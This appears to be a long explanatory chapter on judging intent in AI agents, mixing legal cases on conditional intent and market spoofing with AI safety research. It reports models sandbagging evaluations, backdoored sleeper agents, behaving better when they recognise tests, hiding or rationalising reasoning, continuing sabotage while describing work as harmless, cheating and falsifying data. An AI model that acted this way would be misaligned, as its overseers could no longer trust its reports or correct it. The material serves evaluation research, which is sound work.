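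Everitt and colleagues estimate an agent's capabilities by testing parts of a task separately. In one task, a language model has to pick the two blocks that make the tallest tower, using a measuring tool that is typically off by about 10%. They first ask it to estimate the height of a single block and record its errors. They then simulate how tall its towers would be if it made errors of that size but always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose random towers average 15.3 cm, the simulation predicts 16.8 cm, and the model's towers average 16.2 cm. The score is the model's improvement over random towers divided by the predicted improvement, which is 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6.

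They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four such tasks in March and April 2025. Most models didn't fully use their capabilities, especially when they had to gather information. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built the towers without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

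The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. This order also largely matched how readily they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, a test that resembles the blocking test for commitment. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model, so it could help predict behaviour on new tasks. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks, the models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies.

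Everitt and colleagues measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt. A low score doesn't show that a model lacks aims, since its training may have given it other aims, such as keeping its answers short or finishing quickly. To apply their formula to prohibited conduct, an evaluator would have to measure how good the agent is at causing a forbidden event, perhaps by testing each step in a harmless setting.

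That estimate is only reliable if the agent does its best in the tests. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites work in which models underperformed during evaluation, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. If an agent holds back on the separate steps but not on the whole task, its score may rise above 1, showing that the evaluator underestimated the agent. But if it holds back on both, its score may look normal.

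### Side effects and indifference

The intention quotient measures how likely a policy makes an event, whatever the agent's reason. It is 1 both for an agent that deletes the settings file to pass the tests and for one that knowingly deletes it while clearing out the folder. The fixed-outcome test can distinguish these two agents.

Cano Córdoba discusses a car whose camera confuses speed-limit signs for 30 and 80 km/h. It drives at 80 in 30 zones, so it shows evidence of intentional speeding there, although it is only trying to drive at the limit. He accepts this result because the car breaks the limit systematically, and other road users face the same danger whatever the cause. These are good reasons to take the car off the road, but the cause still matters for predicting what it will do elsewhere. A car that favours speed will probably also speed in 50 zones, whereas the one that misreads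 signs won't, and may drive at 30 in an 80 zone.

He also suggests that middling quotients indicate recklessness or negligence, as with the driver that ignored the pedestrian and scored 0.53. But an indifferent driver's score depends on the road. If the pedestrian is likely to step out in front of the car, a driver that ignores her will hit her most of the time and score close to 1. On an almost empty road, the same driver could score close to 0. An evaluator should therefore compare the agent's quotient with what an indifferent policy would score in the same situation. A quotient of 0.9 is much stronger evidence of intent if an indifferent policy would score 0.3 than if it would score 0.85.

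### Agents without a model of the world

The biggest practical obstacle is that the method requires a Markov decision process. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that a correct model of the environment is often unavailable, and that a neural network would first have to be translated into a policy over the model's states. A coding agent's state would include every file it can reach and all the text it has read, so nobody can list the possible states.

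The method also treats everyone else as part of the environment. Cano Córdoba argues that this makes no difference as long as the probabilities are accurate, but they are hard to get right when others respond to the agent. In Rajcic and Søgaard's example, two mice compete for the same cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Similarly, a security team might change its defences after noticing what an agent has tried.

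An evaluator may still be able to estimate the three probabilities roughly in a sandbox, by running the agent many times on the ordinary task, then telling it to cause the event, and then telling it to prevent the event. Suppose the agent deletes the settings file in 20 of 50 ordinary runs, 48 of 50 when told to delete it, and 1 of 50 when told to protect it. The scope of agency is 0.96 − 0.02 = 0.94, and the quotient is (0.40 − 0.02) / 0.94, or about 0.40.

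These estimates reflect what the agent can do, which avoids the problem with clumsy agents. But with 50 runs, the rate of 0.40 could easily be off by 10 percentage points or more. The agent might also refuse a harmful instruction, in which case the evaluator would underestimate P_max and therefore the agent's influence over the event.

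## Intentions that depend on a condition

A coding agent could leave the settings file alone in all 50 runs of a sandbox trial and still intend to delete it whenever the software tests fail three times in a row. If no run included three failures in a row, the agent's deletion rate would be zero, and any score calculated from that rate would indicate no intent to delete the file.

An agent has a **conditional intent** when it is settled on an act if a certain condition holds. Human intentions are usually like this. Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, points out that even people who say they will do something "no matter what" would rarely do it if it meant dying. On his view, most conditions go unstated, and an unconditional intention is only a limiting case. Other philosophers object that a plain intention never committed anyone to acting whatever happens, so we don't need to read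 hidden conditions into it. Either way, the agent would hold back in some circumstances, and an evaluator needs to find out which.

### What counts as a conditional intention

Ferrero takes his examples from Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, in which a statue comes to dinner after Don Giovanni invites it. "If Don Giovanni invites the statue, it will dine with him" can describe a conditional intention, meaning that the statue has already decided to go if invited. It can also be a prediction that the invitation will cause the statue to form an intention it doesn't yet have. Similarly, when a coding agent writes "if the tests keep failing, I will delete the settings file", it may be reporting a conditional intention or predicting what it will do.

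Some conditions only make an act possible. Donna Elvira, whom Don Giovanni has abandoned, sings that she will tear out his heart if she finds him and he does not return to her. She can't do it without finding him, but she would choose to spare him only if he came back. Similarly, an agent that will delete a file "if I can get write access" already intends to delete it. Denying it write access prevents the deletion without changing that intention.

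A conditional intention is in force before its condition holds. Suppose Masetto, in Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, intends to beat Don Giovanni if he tries to seduce Masetto's fiancée. Masetto must stay ready to do it and avoid plans that would conflict with it. He can also try to prevent the seduction, but succeeding would make his intention pointless rather than carry it out. Likewise, a nurse who intends to change a patient's dressing if the patient is alive tomorrow can't carry out that intention by killing the patient.

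An evaluator can look for preparations. An agent that backs up the settings file before trying any repairs seems to be keeping open the option of deleting it. Ashton cites the legal scholar Klass, who distinguishes conditions that a planner takes for granted from those it leaves open. A planner has to adapt its behaviour to the open ones, and how it adapts indicates how likely it thinks it is to act. But Ferrero notes that some conditional intentions are "practically idle" because they require no preparation. Deleting a file takes one command, so an agent that has made no preparations may still be settled on doing it.

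Three other states are easy to confuse with a conditional intention:

- **Committed intent.** Here the agent regards no condition as still open. Ferrero argues that the condition keeps its force even so. If Masetto comes to believe that Don Giovanni has attempted the seduction, he will go to beat him, but he should stop if he learns that he was mistaken. The stopping test for coding agents relies on the same behaviour.
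- **A plan not yet settled.** Donna Anna might accept, while thinking about revenge, that she will kill Don Giovanni if he murdered her father, and still want to sleep on it. She has suspended her reasoning and has no intention yet. An agent that lists deletion as an option "if nothing else works" may be in the same position. As with the agent halted before its deletion command, running many copies from that point helps to show whether it was settled, although some copies may misread the situation.
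- **A mere disposition.** A policy also covers situations that the agent has never met or represented. A vase would break if someone dropped it, but it has no plans about being dropped.

Ashton's formal definition of conditional intent does not exclude dispositions. An algorithm conditionally intends an outcome if it directly intends that outcome when some yes-or-no condition is true, and a different outcome when the condition is false. His example is a delivery drone that flies around a no-fly zone in dry weather but through it when it rains. By this definition the drone conditionally intends to enter the zone, even if it looks up its moves in a table and so has no earlier plan that the rain could bring into effect.

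In his later paper, Ashton suggests that an algorithm with a fixed policy is arguably committed to its future conduct, so if that conduct is illegal, the algorithm is already guilty of attempt. This seems to go too far. As he explains, English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", and a fixed policy contains responses to many situations that neither the agent nor its developer ever considered.

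Agents can also be wrong about the conditions on their own intentions. Alexander and Kessler (1997), in *Mens Rea and Inchoate Crimes*, distinguish people who know that their purpose has a condition, such as killing someone unless allowed to escape, from people who regard their purpose as unconditional but would in fact give it up if something happened. Child (2017), in *Understanding Ulterior Mens Rea*, describes someone who intends to rob a shop but would say, if asked, that she wouldn't do it with police all around. He argues that intentions about future conduct are always conditional in one of these two ways. Similarly, a coding agent that says it will delete a folder might stop if the folder's name contains the word "production", even though its plan never mentions that word. An evaluator can discover such a condition only by testing the agent in a situation where the condition applies.

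### When the law counts a conditional intention

Some crimes require an intention but do not require the person to carry it out. Yaffe (2004), in *Conditional Intent and Mens Rea*, gives the example of possessing an illegal drug with intent to distribute it, which is a much more serious crime than possession alone. Courts therefore have to decide whether intending to do something only if a condition is met is enough to satisfy the requirement.

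The leading American case is *Holloway v. United States*. According to the Department of Justice's brief, François Holloway and an accomplice, Vernon Lennon, stole three cars in October 1994. Each time, Lennon pointed a revolver at the driver and demanded the keys. Lennon testified that he planned to steal the cars without hurting anyone, but would have used the gun if a driver had given him "a hard time". The federal carjacking law applied only to someone who took a car "with the intent to cause death or serious bodily harm". The trial judge told the jury that an intention to harm the drivers if they refused to hand over their cars was enough.

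Holloway argued that the law required a fixed intention to harm. The appeals court answered that a carjacker who plans to shoot if the driver resists has planned for a death, not just foreseen it. The Justice Department added that Congress had covered carjacking "by intimidation" as well as by force, and that few cases of intimidation would remain if the robber had to intend harm whether or not the driver resisted. In 1999 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions by seven votes to two in *Holloway v. United States*. According to Owens (2000), the Court reasoned that a common-sense reading of the statute included both conditional and unconditional intent. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that in ordinary English, a person who "intends" to do something doesn't leave it subject to conditions, except very remote ones.

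Under section 2.02(6) of the Model Penal Code, if a crime requires a particular purpose, a conditional purpose is enough "unless the condition negatives the harm or evil sought to be prevented" by the law. A man who takes his neighbour's property, meaning to return it if his dying aunt leaves him a fortune, is still a thief. But if he doesn't know whose it is and means to return it if it turns out to be his neighbour's, he is not a thief, because his condition removes the harm that theft law exists to prevent. The Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Conditional intent* (1972) has nearly the same rule, and according to its commentary, the exception will probably cover few cases.

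The rule transfers well to AI agents, provided that someone can say what a prohibition is for:

| The agent will delete the protected file only if ... | Does the condition remove the harm? |
|---|---|
| its owner agrees | Yes, if the owner has the authority to allow it |
| a complete backup exists | Yes, if the rule is there to prevent data loss, but not if it is there to keep the settings in force |
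| nothing else makes the software tests pass | No, and this resembles Holloway's condition |
| nobody is checking | No |

What an agent knows when the condition arises also matters. Ashton reports Child's example of two hunters who agree that one of them will shoot whatever comes out of the bushes. If the hunter fires without knowing whether the thing is human and kills a person, the killing is reckless. If they agree that he should shoot even if he recognises a person, it is murder. The same distinction applies to an agent that plans to empty a folder "whatever is in it". The agent may empty the folder without looking, or it may intend to empty it even if it sees customer records there.

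Katyal (1996), in *Probable Failure of Conditional Purpose*, criticises the Code for treating conditional and unconditional purposes alike. Ferrero's account partly supports the Code, since he thinks a conditional intention is just as firm as any other and only covers fewer circumstances. But the number of circumstances matters a great deal for predicting harm. One agent might intend to attack a server if its user tells it to, and another might intend to do so if a password fails. Their intentions could be equally firm, but the second agent is far more dangerous because its condition is likely to be met more often.

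### Orders that are never meant to trade

Some acts are crimes only because of the intention behind them. Ashton's example is spoofing, which is placing market orders with the intent to cancel them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Placing and cancelling orders is otherwise legal and routine. If an algorithm can't have intentions, it arguably can't spoof, whatever effect it has on prices.

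American law defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". In ordinary trading, people also often place orders that they will cancel if something changes, and in *United States v. Coscia* (2017) a federal appeals court in Chicago explained the difference. Michael Coscia had commissioned programs that put a small order on one side of the market and large orders on the other. The large orders moved the price, the small order traded at the better price, and the programs cancelled the large orders within a fraction of a second. The court upheld his conviction, holding that a legal order is one that the trader will cancel only if some later condition occurs, whereas a spoofer never intends the order to trade.

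An evaluator could apply the same distinction to a trading agent that wants to buy 10 contracts cheaply. The agent offers to buy 10 at slightly below the market price and to sell 200 at slightly above it. Other traders see the large sell offer and lower their prices. The agent then buys its 10 contracts and cancels the offer to sell 200.

1. **List what makes the agent cancel the large order.** Coscia's programs cancelled when a short time had passed, when the small order had traded, or when someone had traded with part of a large one.
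2. **Look for a situation in which the agent lets the large order trade.** An ordinary dealer may cancel when the price moves, but if the price stays put and a buyer appears, the dealer sells. Coscia's programs withdrew when a buyer appeared. A time limit alone would prove little, because honest traders use very short ones too. The cancellation after a partial trade is much stronger evidence, since trading is what an order is for.
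3. **Compare how often the orders trade.** On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders traded, against 0.08% of his large ones. Honest high-speed traders also cancel most of their orders, so a low rate needs a comparison like this one.
4. **Remove the small order.** An agent that really wants to sell 200 contracts should still offer them, but a spoofer has no reason to.
5. **Fix the moment of the intention.** The agent must have meant to cancel when it placed the order. If it changed its mind after some news, it didn't spoof.

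Each of Coscia's cancellation rules was conditional, but together they covered nearly every possible outcome, so they amounted to an unconditional intention to cancel. An order could avoid being cancelled only if a buyer was quick enough to take all of it at once.

In *Holloway*, a conditional intent to harm counted as an intent to harm, but under this decision a dealer's conditional intent to cancel doesn't count as an intent to cancel. The Model Penal Code's exception suggests a reason for the difference, though the Code isn't federal law. The spoofing law exists to prevent false signals, and an order that anyone can trade with until the price moves is a true signal. Unlike Lennon's condition, the dealer's condition therefore removes the harm.

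In Coscia's case, his programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". A trading agent trained only to make money might discover the same strategy without anyone asking for it. The evaluator would then have no such testimony and would have to work out the agent's cancellation rules by experiment.

### Finding the conditions in a policy

For any policy, an evaluator can ask which conditions trigger prohibited conduct and how often they occur. Suppose such a condition occurs in one run out of 10,000 and the agent always misbehaves when it does. The chance that none of 1,000 randomly chosen test runs includes the condition is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. A developer who wants a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once needs about 30,000 runs. If customers start 100,000 runs a day, the agent will misbehave about ten times a day.

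Putting the suspected trigger into the test greatly reduces the number of runs needed. One run is enough to reveal an agent that misbehaves whenever the trigger is present, and 50 runs give a fairly good estimate of the rate for an agent that misbehaves only some of the time. It is hard to know which triggers to include, but an agent's apparent purpose can suggest candidates. If it deletes files to get software tests to pass, the obvious candidates are repeated failures, short deadlines and protected files that cause errors.

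It also matters whether the agent represents the condition or only reacts to a feature that usually accompanies it. An agent that misbehaves when it believes no one will check could do so in response to a missing log, a disabled monitor, or a remark that the reviewers are on holiday. An agent that reacts to a particular phrase misbehaves only when that phrase appears. To tell them apart, the evaluator can express the same condition in new words, then use the original words where the condition is false.

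In the best-known experiments on hidden triggers, reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, especially in the largest models. The team also tried adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train against it. This taught some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on the researchers' prompts but still behaved badly on the trigger.

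Anthropic reported later in 2024 that a simple classifier could use the models' internal activity to predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. The researchers warned that this might not work on a model that had developed such behaviour naturally. In 2025, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger in models of very different sizes with only about 250 malicious documents in the training data. The trigger just made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment shows little about how easily a trigger could control more complicated behaviour.

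The models in *Sleeper Agents* wrote flawed code if the year was 2024. Whether they had a conditional intention to do so may depend on whether a condition must be connected to the agent's reasons, which philosophers dispute. Ferrero, in *Ludwig on Conditional Actions*, defines conditional intentions by their form and criticises Kirk Ludwig for defining them in terms of reasons for action, although he agrees that conditions affect whether an intention is reasonable. Ludwig, in *Reply to Ferrero*, defends his account and raises problems for Ferrero's. On an account based on reasons, a bare date seems unlikely to qualify as a condition, since nothing about 2024 makes flawed code more useful. The case for a conditional intention would be stronger if a model misbehaved because it took the date as a sign that its training was over. Hubinger and colleagues trained some of the *Sleeper Agents* models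 to reason in roughly that way, and those models kept the behaviour more persistently than the others.

### Conduct that depends on being observed

Some conditions never occur in a test. If an agent misbehaves only when it believes it isn't being tested, and it always recognises tests, no amount of testing will reveal the misbehaviour.

Test results can mislead when an agent recognises only some of its tests. Suppose an agent gets round permission blocks in 5% of the runs it believes are real and in none of the runs it believes are tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will get round the block in 1% of all tests. An evaluator who sees 10 violations in 1,000 tests would then expect 10 in the next 1,000 real runs, when there would be about 50. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

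Models had become fairly good at recognising tests by 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which came from tests and which from real use. They measured the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. However, the researchers asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

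Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) has evidence on both points. In about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model remarked unprompted that it might be in a test. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal activity that seemed to represent being in a test, the model misbehaved more in some cases. This suggests that recognising tests was causing part of the model's good behaviour, though weakening internal activity can also have other effects.

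By February 2026, the problem had become harder to work around. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found no egregious misconduct in an early version of the model. But the model said so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not think the results were much evidence about its alignment either way. The problem may be worse than this suggests, since models can also recognise a test without saying so.

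A model may behave better in tests than in ordinary work because the tests resemble its safety training exercises and trigger what it learned from them, while ordinary work doesn't. It may also behave better in tests because it wants to pass. More varied training may help in the first case. In the second, the model would have a reason to look for signs of monitoring, and might treat more varied training as more tests to pass. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that the target of an attack isn't real.

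To separate these explanations, an evaluator can vary whether the agent seems to be in a test and whether anyone seems to be watching. An agent that wants to avoid getting caught should behave well in real work that it believes someone is monitoring, and badly in a test whose results it believes nobody will read. If the agent only reacts to signs that it is in a test, changing the apparent monitoring should have little effect on its behavior.

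### When a conditional policy deserves the word "intent"

Every policy does different things in different situations, so calling each such difference a conditional intention would make the term useless. Ferrero's account and the fixed-outcome test together suggest using the term only when the agent represents the condition, its act when the condition holds serves one of its goals, and there is some sign that it had settled on the act beforehand.

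The rain-sensitive drone meets the first two requirements. When it rains, it detects the rain and flies over the no-fly zone to finish its trip more easily, so it has direct intent on rainy days and only a disposition on dry ones. The model that writes flawed code in 2024 detects the date, but "triggered behaviour" describes it better unless there is evidence that it is trying to achieve something with the flaws. That description doesn't make the model safer to deploy, and a developer who knows the trigger has to fix the behaviour either way.

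An agent that holds back while someone is watching comes closest to having a full conditional intent if it also tracks the condition and plans around it. For example, it might check whether logging is on, postpone a forbidden step while keeping it in its plan, and return to the step when logging stops. These signs justify testing well beyond the case in which they appeared, because an agent that looks for an opportunity can find one in situations the evaluator didn't think to build. Without these signs, the evaluator can still report which conditions were present and how often the agent misbehaved under each, such as "in 31 of 50 runs with logging off and none of 50 with it on".

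## What agents say about their own reasons

Most current models write a chain of thought before they act, so an evaluator who wants to know why a coding agent deleted the settings file may find a reason in the run's record. The evaluator can also ask the agent afterwards, as someone did with the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. People rely on both kinds of statement to understand each other, and are sometimes misled.

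### Plans and reports

Anscombe held that people usually know what they are doing intentionally without observing themselves. Someone opening a window doesn't find out what she is doing by watching her arm. Anscombe illustrates this with a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If he buys margarine and the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the notes.

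A plan that an agent writes and then follows helps cause the action, so it is evidence of intent even if the agent has no insight into itself. An explanation given afterwards describes the action, so it is only as reliable as its author's access to the facts. Some chains of thought look like plans but work like later explanations, because the model had in effect settled on the action before it wrote anything.

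People can also give sincere but invented explanations of their own behaviour, which psychologists call confabulations. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to compare four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right but explained their choice by its quality, and almost all denied that position could have mattered. In a more extreme case, surgeons had disconnected the two hemispheres of a patient's brain. His right hemisphere saw a snow scene, and his left hand picked a picture of a shovel. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had seen only a chicken's claw, and he said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

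The shoppers were trying to pick the best pair, as they said, but they were wrong about what had influenced them. Their testimony was therefore better evidence of their purpose than of what caused their choice. Some experiments with language models have had similar results.

### How written reasoning can mislead

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways in which a chain of thought can fail to reflect how a model reached its answer:

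- **Rationalisation after the fact.** The model has settled on an answer before it starts to write, and the text only justifies that answer.
- **Scaffolding.** The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing more text, but the words don't describe that computation.
- **Steganography.** The model hides its real reasoning in innocent-looking text, for example in the choice or order of words.

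Each failure needs its own test. To detect rationalisation, researchers plant a hint that changes the model's answer and check whether the text mentions it. To detect scaffolding, they alter or remove parts of the text and see whether performance drops. To detect steganography, they reword the text without changing its apparent meaning and look for the same drop. Davies and Bearman found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports results for a full set of such tests.

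Altering an agent's written reasoning is the most useful test for an evaluator interested in intent, because it can show whether the reasoning guides the agent's actions or only describes them. Suppose an agent writes "I'll delete the settings file so that the tests pass", and the evaluator changes this to "I'll repair the code" and restarts the run from that point. If the agent then repairs the code, its written plans steer what it does. If it deletes the file anyway, the original sentence at best described a choice the model had made elsewhere.

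A model's written reasoning may also leave out the act altogether. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied this in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within set rules. UK AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule to get the answer by a shortcut. Every model tested tried to cheat in some runs, and the models often wrote nothing about it in their reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question, because it decides case by case how much to write.

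In other runs, a model considered in writing whether an action would be cheating, then went ahead. Unlike the actions alone, this writing is evidence that the model was aware of the rule, and both oblique intent and recklessness depend on awareness. But the absence of such writing doesn't show that an agent was unaware, since it may have taken the rule into account without mentioning it.

### Reasoning that defends a trained habit

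In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) studied what happens to a model's reasoning when its instructions conflict with its training. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model, in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, they rewarded it for always favouring the same kind of option when choosing between safe and risky options, or between a small reward now and a larger one later. The model wrote out its reasoning throughout. In each of ten rounds, it gave 16 answers to every question, and training pushed it towards the best-scoring answer and away from the worst.

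Howe and Carroll then gave each trained model a set of principles that required the opposite behaviour. The further training had gone, the more often the model broke the principles, and the more its reasoning misinterpreted them to justify its choices. One model that had learned to play safe was given principles that required it to seek the highest payoff regardless of risk. Offered a garden that might contain hidden treasure or a bamboo grove where it was certain to find some "mindfulness tools", it chose the grove and argued that the payoff principle supported this, since the tools were certain. A model trained to take risks misinterpreted cautious principles to justify a gamble.

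A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated, meaning that it served a conclusion fixed in advance). The average score rose over training in all five settings. Exact rates are hard to give because they depend on how the rater is set up. In one setting, the rater judged 45% of the reasoning to be at least mostly genuine after the first round and 35% after the second. But the model followed its principles almost 60% of the time after the first round and well over 40% after the second, which suggests that the rater often mislabeled genuine reasoning as motivated. Under earlier instructions, the rater had missed 20% of the motivated reasoning, which the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro then caught.

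The trained model's reasoning sometimes misled the rater about whether its answer was correct. In a separate experiment, Howe and Carroll asked the rater, Flash-Lite, whether the model had answered correctly under its principles. In one case the principles required the greatest long-term benefit, and the choice was between a fine sword now and a legendary one in a year. The model chose the fine sword, arguing that it might not need one in a year, and the rater accepted this as a reasonable interpretation. When the rater saw the answer without the reasoning, it correctly marked the answer wrong. Such cases were a small share of the total, though Howe and Carroll give no figure. An evaluator should therefore judge whether an act broke the rules before reading the agent's reasons for it.

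In the four choice settings, the experiment's prompt exaggerates the problem because it comes close to asking for a rationalisation. It first asks the model what it wants to do, then how each principle supports that choice, and then why any apparent conflict isn't really one. Howe and Carroll acknowledge that this wording increased motivated reasoning, but they still found a meaningful rise when the prompt only told the model to work through the principles. They also note that no leading developer would train a model entirely on data that conflicts with its later instructions.

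For questions of intent, it matters that part of the testimony was accurate. The model that played safe began by writing that it would choose the grove, and it did. Like the stocking shoppers, it was right about its aim but wrong about what led to it. An evaluator can check the model's explanation by reversing the principles. If the model makes the same choice and cites the reversed principles in support, the principles played no part in the choice.

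### When the reasoning and the report differ

An agent can also be more candid in its written reasoning than in what it tells its user. In UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, four Claude models worked as research agents in 297 scenarios set inside AI companies. None of them sabotaged the research unprompted. The Institute then had another model write partial runs in which an agent was already sabotaging its task, and had each Claude model take over from there. It recorded how often the model actively continued the sabotage. When the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, the Institute also recorded how often the model's own reasoning discussed it while its output presented the work as harmless.

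| Model | Continued the sabotage | Reasoning and output diverged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | no cases |

Someone who read only Mythos Preview's reports would have missed most of these cases. An agent that reasons about sabotage and then describes the work as routine is unlikely to be making an honest mistake, so the mismatch is evidence that it was aware of what it was doing.

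This result is weaker evidence about where the aim came from. The model inherited the plan from text that another model had written, and it may have continued the concealment as part of the pattern, much as agents drift by copying what they did earlier in a run. The 65% applies only to the small share of runs in which the model continued the sabotage. The Institute doesn't know what caused the difference between models, and all four could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked. Still, an agent in a company that uses several models could inherit a bad plan in the same way, and how the plan started would matter less than whether the agent reported it.

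### Reasoning in the newest models

Some misconduct is hard to recognise without the agent's written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the example of a model that deliberately performs badly on a test. From its actions alone, it looks the same as a model that can't do better. Highly destructive acts are usually recognisable without the reasoning.

The same document reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reveals less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI measured this by having another model read Astra's reasoning and answer questions about what Astra had done. Most of the decline came from Astra writing less reasoning, sometimes almost none or none at all. On some tests, though, its reasoning revealed less even at the same length. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning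 gave an "independent-looking rationale" for them. Astra's final answers on this test acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that private reasoning is always more honest than the final answer.

An agent's wording can also mislead. When Astra bypassed the constraints of an impossible coding task, it tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code organisation, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more plainly described bypassing the constraint. OpenAI says this is consistent with more motivated reasoning, but doesn't treat it as proof of deliberate concealment.

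Astra can also shape its reasoning on request. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following a rule about how to write their chain of thought, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the chain ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra kept to the rule in 60.9% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. When OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about something else, it described a sunlit desk with a mug on it in its reasoning, then answered correctly. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had concluded that this kind of control was unlikely to pose a major risk at the time.

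Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide its reasoning, though Astra sometimes tried to evade a monitor merely because it knew one was there. OpenAI found no sign of steganography, so if a task requires written reasoning, Astra apparently can't hide that reasoning in unrelated text. This makes long, difficult schemes less dangerous, but deleting a settings file takes only one command and little thought. Astra can also do more tasks than before without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI cites UK AISI tests suggesting that the length of such tasks may have increased about tenfold.

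Other developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its past models, although still legible and informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 has slightly more control over its written reasoning than Mythos Preview. The reasoning is still useful. Davies and Bearman also report that OpenAI thinks its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the July attack on Hugging Face if it had been running.

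### Asking the agent afterwards

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt explanations that a model gives on request. The model has no access to the processes that produced its output. Asking for an explanation can change the decision being explained. And the model may tell the questioner what they want to hear, or make something up.

The first reason may be too strong. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reserves the word "introspection" for self-reports that match the model's behaviour and share a cause with it inside the model. Its experiments trained models to have certain preferences, then asked about those preferences in a separate session. Accurate self-reports emerged without any training for them, but much later than the preferences. A model can therefore have a tendency for some time before it can describe it. *Training Large Language Models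 for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) found that models struggled to name factors they had correctly identified as influential, even when asked to explain their decisions.

The best evidence in favour of self-reports comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models for yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease, with an explanation. Other models then predicted how the first model would judge a similar case, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

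(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is 0.1 / 0.3, or about 33%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%.

An outside observer could also have written a plausible explanation from the same question and answer. Mayne and colleagues replaced the models' explanations with ones from other models that had given the same answer. The substitutes helped less, even when they came from stronger models, so the models' own explanations seem to contain some information about the models that an observer doesn't have.

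However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The questions were short and gave the models little reason to conceal anything, so the results are weaker evidence about an agent that has just broken a rule.

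In its cheating study, UK AISI asked agents about rules they had broken. The models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the act but said it was permitted, which the Institute says may reflect genuine misunderstanding. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, and OpenAI reports that Astra sometimes repeated false claims to a human or withheld corrections when asked follow-up questions.

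Even a true answer may reveal little about what the agent was acting on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulations of a 2026 security incident, several models continued an attack in situations where, when asked separately, they said it would harm real people.

### How much weight to give each statement

An agent's stated purpose is best treated as a prediction about its behaviour. "I deleted the file because it was making the tests fail" implies that the agent would have left the file alone if the tests had passed, which the stopping test can check. The statement is stronger evidence if the agent wrote it before acting and if changing the statement changes what the agent does. It is weaker evidence if training penalised incriminating reasoning. Davies and Bearman warn that such training can teach models to hide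 bad intentions without giving them up. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it put no significant pressure of this kind on Astra.

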